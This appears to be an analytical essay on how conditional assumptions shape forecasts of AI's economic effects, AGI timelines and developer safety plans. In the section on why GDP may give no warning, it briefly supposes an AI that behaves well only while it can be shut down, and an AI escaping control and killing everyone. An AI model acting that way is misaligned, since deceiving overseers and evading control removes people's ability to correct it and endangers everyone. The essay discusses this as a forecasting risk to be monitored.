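CBO's published alternatives to the baseline don't go far into the tails. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* examines four scenarios that would increase deficits between 2027 and 2036. The worst adds $379 billion to projected deficits of $24.4 trillion, or about 1.6 percent. These scenarios help identify which variables the budget is sensitive to, but they show little about how bad outcomes could get. In an earlier overview, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, CBO said that even the direction of AI's effects on the budget was uncertain. Its 0.1-point allowance for AI conveys little of that uncertainty.

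### Projections that hold AI still

Some economic projections assume that AI will not get much better, a condition that is easier to miss. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. Aghion and Bunel estimated that AI would add between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, starting from a list of tasks that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, could do with the help of other software. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated only about 0.07 points a year, because he found that most of the tasks exposed to AI were either worth little or could not yet be automated reliably.

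That argument depends on the words "not yet". An estimate based on what AI can do at one date holds for later years only if AI's capabilities stay roughly the same. At the other extreme, Anton Korinek modeled an economy that already has AGI and found that productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year. Karger and colleagues point out that skeptics and optimists partly agree about how automation affects growth but apply that reasoning to different levels of AI capability. Much of the gap between headline figures of 0.07 and 18 comes from different assumptions about technology, though readers may take it for a disagreement about economics.

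Assuming that AI will not improve can be sensible for a short forecast. Companies take years to reorganize around a new tool, so in the next two or three years they will mostly adopt tools that already exist. The assumption gets worse with every year the projection covers, and economists have used it for ten-year projections.

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters largely accept the same economic logic and disagree about AI's effect on the economy mainly because they differ over whether transformative AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues designed a survey that could test this claim by asking people what they expected overall and then what they would expect if AI progress were fast.

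### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and got usable answers from 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished it, so those who did may be unusual. The economists were younger and more often European than the group invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location changed the results little.

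Participants first read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers do years of work in months or days. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

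Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0 percent chance on average, compared with 47.4 percent for the moderate one and 38.6 percent for the slow one. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6 percent chance, and the public gave it 18.1 percent. The survey closed in February 2026, so these figures don't reflect AI's progress since then.

Participants then forecast the growth of the American economy, both unconditionally and under each scenario. The figures below are group medians for average annual growth from 2045 to 2049. The AI experts are the company and policy groups combined.

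| Group | Unconditional forecast | If AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists also expected 2.5 percent for 2025 to 2029. This was above eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, but barely above the recent average of 2.4 percent. In their written explanations, the economists most often said that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and computers had. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

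Growth of 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario would be a large change by recent standards, making the economy about 25 percent larger by 2050 than in the unconditional forecast. But it is remarkably low for a world in which machines do most things better than people, and it is below the American average of about 4.1 percent between 1951 and 1973.

The economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5 percent growth is close to the historical trend because the rapid-progress scenario adds little to it. If the medians are treated as means, which is only roughly right, the forecast combines a 14 percent chance of 3.5 percent growth with 2.34 percent growth in all other cases. The rapid scenario therefore adds only about 0.16 percentage points. If the economists had expected 10 percent growth under rapid progress, the overall forecast would be 3.4 percent. Forecasters can arrive at a number close to the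 trend because they think rapid progress is unlikely or because they expect it to change growth little, and these economists held both views to some degree.

How reassuring the forecasts look also depends on which number one reads. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' distributions for 2050 under the rapid scenario, the 90th percentile of growth was 8.4 percent. The job forecasts were even more spread out, with about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would have or be seeking work, compared with about 62 percent today. Growth of 5 or 6 percent is well within the range for the rapid scenario. *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* (Ma, 2026) reported in October that stabilizing the federal debt without changing taxes or spending would require growth of that size, and that CBO's director doubted it would come. The AI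 experts' median for the rapid scenario, 5.3 percent, would be enough to stabilize the debt.

To test Cunningham's claim, Karger and colleagues measured how much of the spread (variance) in forecasts came from disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is, and how much came from disagreement about its effects. They found that forecasts of the long-run economy differed mainly because people disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it. If that is right, better forecasts of AI capability would resolve less of the disagreement than Cunningham supposed. The result is limited, however, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the calculation, and some experts had forecast much higher growth.

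### How a catastrophe fits into a growth forecast

The survey called its unconditional forecasts "all-things-considered", so they should in principle include the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. None of the three scenarios describes a catastrophe, because they cover what AI can do, not its effects. But in their explanations for the rapid scenario, some economists mentioned existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster) as something that could hold back GDP, along with social unrest and people leaving the workforce.

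A forecaster who sees some chance of extinction has no obvious way to report it in the survey. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8 percent chance of extinction before 2045, and otherwise expects growth to follow a bell curve centered on 2.5 percent with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the forecaster counts extinction as the lowest possible growth outcome, the median falls only to about 2.4 percent, while the 10th percentile falls from about 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. But someone who expected a long stagnation could give the same answer.

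Karger and colleagues then take another median, reporting the group's middle answer for each percentile. Even if 20 of the 69 economists had lowered their 10th percentile because they feared extinction, the group's figure might have hardly changed. Karger and colleagues defend this method by citing research suggesting that it may give more accurate forecasts than averaging the distributions.

The pooled distributions keep more of the disagreement, but they don't help much here. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and a smooth curve through three points has no separate probability mass at extinction. Their chart also groups all negative growth under one marker, so a country shrinking by half a percent a year would appear in the same place as a country with nobody left in it.

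A more basic problem is that the survey's growth question has no answer if humanity dies out before the forecast period. If that happened in 2035, the growth rate from 2045 to 2049 would be zero divided by zero. Forecasters might reasonably have answered only for futures in which humanity survives, even though the question didn't call for that assumption. The survey can't show how many did this. Its 2.5 percent figure is therefore good evidence of the growth economists expect if the economy still exists, but very weak evidence of how likely they think that is.

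### Scenarios without probabilities

Some economists avoid these problems by describing several futures without saying how likely each one is. In their paper on the federal budget, for example, Dynan and colleagues start from CBO's projections and add four scenarios for AI's effects over the next 30 years. In the mildest, productivity grows by an extra 0.5 points a year and everyone's income rises in proportion. Two others keep the same extra growth but give the gains to the richest fifth of the population, and one of these adds job losses. In the most extreme, productivity grows by an extra full point a year, employment falls by about 6 percent, and all the gains go to owners of capital.

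Even the mildest AI scenario, which is well short of a tail scenario, would alter the long-run federal budget. CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Dynan and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth would lower the 2056 figure by 39 percentage points, about half of the projected rise. They warn that part of this reduction may not materialize, because the estimate assumes that Congress will let much federal spending shrink relative to the economy, which it has rarely done for long.

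Dynan and colleagues write that assigning probabilities to the scenarios seems "exceedingly difficult" and recommend looking for policies that would work in all of them. This is a reasonable way to plan when nobody trusts the probabilities, and it keeps readers from mistaking any one scenario for a prediction.

Still, choosing which scenarios to include already means judging which ones are likely enough to matter. Dynan and colleagues are open about much of what they leave out. They set aside national security, regulation and the rest of the world, and they name three other outcomes they don't explore: AI might have little effect, it might reduce inequality, or people might use their higher incomes to work less. All three would put less strain on the government than the paper's four scenarios. Explosive growth and loss of human control are not among the four scenarios or the three unexplored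 outcomes. A policy that works in all four scenarios could fail completely in a future outside them, and without probabilities a reader can't tell how much that should matter.

### The Dallas Fed's extinction line

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a June 2025 article by Wynne and Derr published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts American GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and several possible paths to 2050, including extreme ones. One path continues the historical growth rate of about 1.9 percent a year. Another shows a benign "singularity", in which machines improve themselves faster and faster until they can produce everything and scarcity ends. A third shows a singularity in which the machines turn malevolent and humanity dies out.

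Wynne and Derr describe both extreme scenarios as hypothetical and give them little weight because there is "little empirical evidence" for either. They prefer a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. In that scenario, GDP per person in 2050 would be only a few thousand dollars higher than on the historical path.

The 0.3 figure is the low end of Goldman Sachs's estimate, which runs from 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a median of 1.5. Over ten years, output per person would rise by about 3 percent at 0.3 points a year and about 16 percent at 1.5. The preference for a modest outcome therefore affects the forecast even without tail scenarios.

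Scant evidence justifies a low probability only if we would expect more evidence were the probability high. Nobody can have observed an AI catastrophe that ended humanity, whether its chance of happening by 2050 is 0.1 percent or 20 percent. Even a long record without one doesn't settle much. An event with a 1.9 percent chance of happening each year has about a 5 percent chance of not happening in 155 years, the length of the Dallas chart, and about a 38 percent chance of happening in the 25 years to 2050. So even if AI had been around since 1870, the record alone couldn't rule out a 38 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050, though it would give no reason to believe that figure.

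The case for a low probability is better for explosive growth. Growth in living standards stayed close to 1.9 percent through the arrival of electricity, the car engine and the computer, though each looked revolutionary. That is evidence about how economies absorb new technology, and more recent data point the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth still appeared small in mid-2026, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably had older causes.

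But such data should change a forecast only a little. Suppose someone gave explosive growth a 10 percent chance, and thought a visible jump in productivity by now was 30 percent likely if explosive growth was coming and 5 percent likely otherwise. Having seen no jump, they should lower their estimate to about 7.6 percent. The economists in Karger's survey expected a long delay between a new technology and its effect on productivity, and anyone who agrees with them should lower their estimate even less.

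The history of growth is even weaker evidence about extinction. Steady growth after electrification shows that electrification didn't transform the economy overnight, but no one feared that electrical systems would take control from people. To estimate the risk from AI, a forecaster needs arguments about how AI systems behave, how well people can control them and how much power they will have. The uncertainty of those arguments supports a wide range more than a low number. One objection is that people can imagine any number of disasters without evidence, and most of them must be very unlikely, or humanity would have faced one already. That is a fair reason to give a purely imagined scenario a low starting probability. It is a weaker reason when scientists in the field take the danger seriously enough to call for guidelines, as Wynne and Derr themselves say they do.

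Wynne and Derr's short article about productivity didn't need to settle any of this, and by including an extinction line in their chart, they told readers more than most official projections do. But the chart doesn't give a probability for extinction. "Little weight" could mean one in 10,000 or one in 20, and a reader deciding how much to spend on prevention would choose very different amounts depending on which it was.

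### Why GDP may give no warning

A baseline forecast could plausibly leave out some AI catastrophes until signs of them appeared in economic data. If AI pushed tens of millions of people out of work and caused years of unrest, for example, the job figures would show it early. A sudden loss of control might not show up in the data until it was too late.

Suppose two hypothetical economies both have a GDP of 100 in 2026 and grow by 2.5 percent a year, reaching about 141 in 2040. That year, an AI system in one of them escapes human control and kills everyone. Growth, investment and productivity up to that point could be the same in both, so even an economist with perfect data on these measures couldn't tell beforehand which economy would be destroyed.

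GDP could grow strongly even if the AI systems contributing to it were dangerous, because it measures the market value of what people and machines produce, and the value of useful work doesn't depend on whether the system doing it is safe. If a badly aligned system behaves well for as long as people are able to shut it down, all its work in the meantime adds to output, as does the money spent on building it. In the third quarter of 2026, the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026), and investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 percent. CBO's January forecast for that quarter had been 2.1 percent. Consumer spending also contributed to the growth, but the spending on AI would count toward GDP in the same way if the systems running on those computers later proved dangerous.

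Good economic news could be a bad sign. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent, and the most capable AI brings both more growth and more danger, so that the chance of an economic boom is 60 percent in the years before a catastrophe and 30 percent otherwise. After seeing a boom, a forecaster should raise the chance of catastrophe to about 9.5 percent. A baseline updated only for growth would also rise, and would look more reassuring. To notice this kind of danger in time, people would have to monitor the AI systems themselves, through capability tests and reports of cases in which the systems evaded control.

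## AI timelines and the conditions attached to them

Growth forecasts give little warning of dangerous AI, so people who plan for it usually want a timeline for AI itself. These timelines are conditional too. A forecaster may assume that no war interrupts research, that no government stops it, or that somebody will be around to confirm the result. Most of these assumptions make the date earlier than in an unconditional forecast, by anything from a few days to many years.

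### A survey with and without the condition

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023 and published in a journal two years later. AI has moved so quickly since then that the forecast dates are mostly of historical interest. The survey is still useful because Grace and colleagues asked about two very similar milestones and attached a condition to only one of them, which comes close to testing the condition's effect.

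One milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For this question, respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The other milestone was full automation of labor, reached when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The question about it did not include that instruction. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt.

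| Question | Assumes no major disruption | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | Yes | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | No | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The median forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation are 69 years apart. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should nearly match. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know why the dates differ so much, but they mention the instruction about disruption as one possible reason.

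An exponential curve through the 10 and 50 percent points for HLMI reaches about 93 percent by 2116. Suppose the people who answered the other question held the same views about technology but also allowed for a disaster that would permanently end AI research. By a rough calculation, they would have to give that disaster a probability of about 46 percent to bring 93 percent down to 50.

That would be a very bleak view, and it doesn't fit the earlier dates. The same curve reaches about 33 percent by 2037, but respondents gave full automation only a 10 percent chance by then. Disruption would have to be 70 percent likely by 2037 to explain that difference, and the chance that a permanent halt has occurred can't then fall to 46 percent by 2116. A delay of several decades could fit both figures, but only if most AI researchers expected one to begin within 14 years, which is hard to believe. A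 more ordinary allowance for disaster would move the HLMI median only a little, from 2047 to about 2051 with a 10 percent chance of a permanent halt, or to about 2057 with a 20 percent chance.

So the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap. Another explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. People may also think of an occupation as more than its tasks.

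Wording unrelated to disasters can also have large effects. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The median was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. The combined median also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a larger shift than a 20 percent chance of permanent disruption would have caused. Researchers could measure the effect of the instruction directly by giving it to a random half of the respondents.

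### A panel's date for AGI

A more recent survey includes its condition in the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters. This wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

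The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen if it did. AGI here means an AI system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much as the human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree, and a median year of 2050 if it did. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

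The 2050 date therefore applies only to the futures in which the panel agrees. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough unconditional forecast:

| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 62.5 is 50. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s, seven or eight years later than the published one. The early part of the forecast changes less, with the date for a one in four chance of AGI moving from 2039 to about 2042.

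This conversion is approximate because it assumes that the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, and because it multiplies the median answers to two separate questions, which may have come from different people. If the panelists who doubt that AGI will come are also the ones who expect it late, the median of the panelists' individual unconditional dates could differ from this estimate by some years. A panelist who gave AGI less than an even chance would have no unconditional median before 2100. The institute could calculate the panel's median exactly from the individual answers.

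The remaining 20 percent includes not only the chance that AGI proves too hard to build, but also futures in which a war or a ban holds AI back until after 2100, and futures in which AGI exists but the panel can't agree that it does. A system that met the standard also wouldn't count if the company that built it never sold it.

The 20 percent may include futures in which AGI kills everyone before the panel can vote. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive this century but gives such futures a 15 percent chance. The correct answer to the question is then 85 percent, and readers will mistake the missing 15 points for doubt that AGI will be built. If early AGI is also the most dangerous kind, leaving out these futures makes the conditional date later, through the selection effect described earlier.

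This problem may be small. The system has to be on the market to count, so the panel would probably have some time to notice it. Panelists may also have read the question as asking when AGI will exist. Few of them will be alive in 2099, so most can't have taken the vote literally. But the question doesn't distinguish a panelist who fears extinction from one who thinks AI is overrated.

The panel's forecast allows for political delays, because nobody told the panelists to assume there would be none. The best-known forecasts of very early AGI now leave out such delays. The two kinds of forecast differ mostly because the forecasters disagree about the technology, but anyone comparing their dates is also comparing a forecast that includes delays with one that does not.

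### Forecasting progress at full speed

Many of those early dates come from the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its members have revised their timelines several times since. In a January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they described their "all-things-considered" forecasts as forecasts of what will happen in the world.

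In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave technical reasons, mainly faster progress in AI coding, and did not say whether the dates allowed for a government slowdown.

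*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) includes an appendix clarifying whether the AI Futures Project's forecasts account for non-technical slowdowns. The project had implied in its supplementary materials that they did, but its members hadn't thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided that from then on they would forecast what happens if AI progresses "as fast as is technically feasible".

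They deserve credit for disclosing the change, but it makes their older forecasts hard to compare with the new ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if development continues at full speed, an automated coder is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, but also sees a 20 percent chance of a halt that prevents it. The median is 5 years away at full speed and 6.25 years away once the halt is included. Leaving out the halt would move the forecaster's median 15 months earlier without any new evidence, nearly as far as Kokotajlo's median moved in April. The August decision would not have changed the forecasts of members who had always assumed full speed. Readers can't tell how much of the project's record includes the chance of a halt and how much assumes full speed.

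The August update still calls the forecasts "all-things-considered", and they do account for more than the project's model does. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident, and lowered it to 60 percent, partly to account for "unknown unknowns". But the forecasts now leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, even though it is a known uncertainty. Someone who remembered the January definition would naturally take the new dates as predictions of what will happen.

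The project set this condition because it considers a full-speed forecast more informative than one that weighs various degrees of slowdown. This is clearly right for some purposes. A government deciding whether to slow AI down wants to know how much time it has if it does nothing, and it can't learn that from a forecast that already includes its decision. A very early date could also frighten governments into acting, and an accurate unconditional forecast would have to account for that effect.

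Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, shows how such a forecast can be useful. He puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions", and concludes that in many of the futures where the leading company fails to make its AI safe, only a pause or a drastic slowdown in the next 6 to 12 months would avoid a catastrophe. He needs the full-speed date because it is the deadline for intervening. A pension fund or a student choosing a career can't slow AI down, so they need to know when superintelligence is likely to arrive after accounting for other people's decisions.

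### A war over Taiwan

The same forecasters had already faced criticism for leaving out another kind of interruption. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticized most AI forecasts for considering a war between the United States and China only as a fight about AI. It argued that China might attack Taiwan for unrelated reasons, years before either government takes AGI seriously. When the essay appeared, bettors on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at around 22 percent by the end of 2027 and around 37 percent before 2030. The author thought the first figure was a bit high and had bet against it, but noted that these markets probably didn't count a blockade.

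How much this would change a timeline depends largely on how long the chip industry would take to recover, and the essay cites two estimates. One is that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker. The other is that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. If the chance of war is 37 percent and a war would delay AI by 20 months, the average delay is about 7 months; if a war would delay AI by 15 years, the average is about five and a half years. Both averages are probably too high, because AI companies could keep using the chips they already had and AGI might arrive before the war. A war could also lead governments to spend heavily on military AI, although the author expects it to slow progress overall.

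The author accepts that a model can reasonably ignore such shocks, but thinks forecasters should say when they do so and, if the shock is fairly likely, give its probability. The author's example is the AI Futures Project, whose all-things-considered forecasts did not mention the possibility of a conflict. In its August condition, the project does say that it is setting such shocks aside, at least for government action, but it gives no probability. The condition is also vague about war. If missiles destroyed the chip factories, AI could still be advancing "as fast as is technically feasible" in the circumstances, but the project is unlikely to have meant that.

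The criticism is also weaker when timelines are short. The critic says that ignoring an unrelated war was reasonable when many people expected AI to take off in about 2027, because there was little time for a war to start. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project returned to a forecast of 2027.

### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. A company with this system would do better using only AI for its research than using a team of the best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 percent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

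Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the probability of that much acceleration by November was less than 4 percent.

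They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027. Extending the speedup that staff report from using AI gave mid-2028. Running their main model on only the futures that matched METR's figure gave February 2027. This agreement is some evidence that the technical forecast doesn't depend on one method. But every method assumes that nobody slows AI down on purpose, so the agreement isn't evidence about politics.

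The model depends on at least one more condition. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of it and noted that both versions use a fixed projection for the growth of computing power. He thought this was reasonable for about two years, "absent a market crash". The forecast's stated exclusion of deliberate slowdowns does not cover a crash, but the model cannot produce one.

Lifland and colleagues stated the main condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", in the same sentence as the forecast. They also wrote that if the superhuman researcher is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause or slow down development. A reader who agrees should hope for a slowdown substantial enough to delay the superhuman researcher beyond the forecast date.

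How much the condition changes the forecast depends on how likely a long slowdown is. Suppose "likely" means a 60 percent chance that the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 if development continues at full speed. A 10 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into a later year lowers the unconditional chance to 54 percent. A 30 percent chance of such a slowdown lowers it to 42 percent, which means the milestone probably won't arrive in 2027.

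By late 2026, a slowdown was a real possibility. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, whose acceleration was the main evidence for the 2027 forecast. This support was still far from an actual slowdown, and the employees wrote that the tools did not yet exist.

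### What a six-week delay changes

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay gave forecasters a small test of the condition. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files anyone would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision.

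A day later, Lifland (2026) published an estimate from the project's model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff and existing models can keep finding improvements while the training run is on hold.

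Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland modeled both waiting periods. Gould and Bostock (2026) also ran the project's model, and reported the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
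|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | about 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They point out that Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two", and that his proposals would not provide it.

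Ignoring a delay like Anthropic's therefore barely changes the project's forecast date. If the 60 percent chance in the earlier example is spread evenly over 2027, a three-day delay lowers it by about half a percentage point. Doubts about the technology matter far more. In ronbodkin's variant, changing only how fast AI gets better at judging which results have real value moves the automation of white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

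But this tests only the mildest part of what the condition excludes, because one company postponed one stage of training and kept working. An international agreement that slowed every company for years, like the project's own Plan A, would be a much larger slowdown. A model of research speed also cannot show whether Anthropic's decision makes such a slowdown more likely. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was both infeasible and undesirable, which suggests that the first company to delay has no plans to go much further, although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

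It is also unclear whether the November condition still holds. Lifland and colleagues had assumed no "substantial" slowdown, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Amodei was considering how far a company would fall behind its competitors and Lifland was considering how much a delay would change the date when AI becomes dangerous. But the condition can't be checked unless the forecaster says how long a delay would count as substantial.

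A short delay may also reduce risk more than it changes the date. If Anthropic uses six weeks to stop someone from stealing its next model, a timeline will not show the benefit.

### How conditions get lost in reporting

Stating a forecast's conditions helps only if readers see them. In its January 2026 post, the AI Futures Project named five news articles that it said misreported its forecasts, in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. Three implied that the group had been confident some milestone would arrive in 2027. Four compared the old mode, the single most likely year, with a newer figure of a different kind. Those four also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the dates came from Lifland's settings.

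Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. By January 2026 it had moved about two and a half years later, to December 2030. The change looks a year longer when measured from the 2027 in the scenario's title, which was a mode, not a median. Confusing Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's produced a larger error, because Lifland's median at the time was about four years later.

The project accepted part of the blame. It had not reported its new mode or its old medians prominently, and it changed the website's default settings after the articles came out. The five articles were chosen by people who were annoyed by them, so they can't show how often journalists get forecasts wrong. They also don't show journalists omitting a slowdown condition, since the group had not yet settled on one. They do show that newspapers can leave out a forecast's uncertainty, who made it and which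 statistic is being quoted. The *Daily Mirror* went further and promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", which turns a forecast of what AI will be able to do into a date for extinction.

Forecasters can make this kind of mistake in their own reports. In its first report on the expert panel, in November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had described three scenarios and asked what percentage of the panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The 23 percent was the average expert's forecast of the share of panelists who would choose "rapid."

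A forecast of a vote share can differ widely from a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 80 percent of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10 percent to say that it did. Her forecast of the vote share is 0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 10, or 17 percent, compared with her probability of 10 percent. Someone who is certain that 17 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would give the same forecast.

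Asking about votes was sensible because nobody can objectively settle which of three long descriptions best fits the world, but the institute can count votes and reward accurate answers. The institute also corrected the report after readers raised the problem on an online forum in November. By early December the text said that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but the simpler version had been circulating for some weeks.

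The eighth wave improved on this by asking for an actual probability that most of the panel would agree. The Forecasting Research Institute gives both the 80 percent and the condition on the date in its text, but its heading for the result omits the condition and presents 2050 as the median date for AGI. Someone who reads only the heading will put the median seven or eight years too early.

The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 lost its condition in the same way. The full title of the November post says that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It doesn't mention a slowdown, and the condition appears only in brackets in the text. News of Anthropic's delay also lost a qualification. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the announcement accurately, including "at least six weeks", but the title presents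 the minimum as a fixed length and a delay in training one model as a pause in all pretraining.

In most of these cases, the people who dropped the condition knew it well and had written it out in full a few lines further down, so careless journalism doesn't explain the omission. A title usually has room for a date but not for an assumption, and the title is the part that other people repeat.

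## Assumptions in AI developers' safety plans

An AI developer that publishes a safety plan is also forecasting that its precautions will keep the risk of disaster low, provided AI develops roughly as the company expects. Readers tend to look at the precautions, but the plan may fail if the company is wrong about how AI will develop.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) states its assumptions unusually clearly. For most risks, it recommends releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear. It treats "severe harm", meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity, differently because waiting for the first case would be too dangerous. But early precautions rest on little evidence and may turn out to be useless or harmful. As a compromise, DeepMind plans to prepare now for dangers that foreseeable improvements in AI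 could bring, and to postpone work on others, such as those from superintelligence, until there is more evidence. This works only if the company can recognize the postponed dangers early enough to prepare for them.

### DeepMind's five assumptions

| Assumption | What DeepMind does because of it |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep building AI with today's broad methods, which rely on computing power, data and learning | Designs safeguards to fit those methods |
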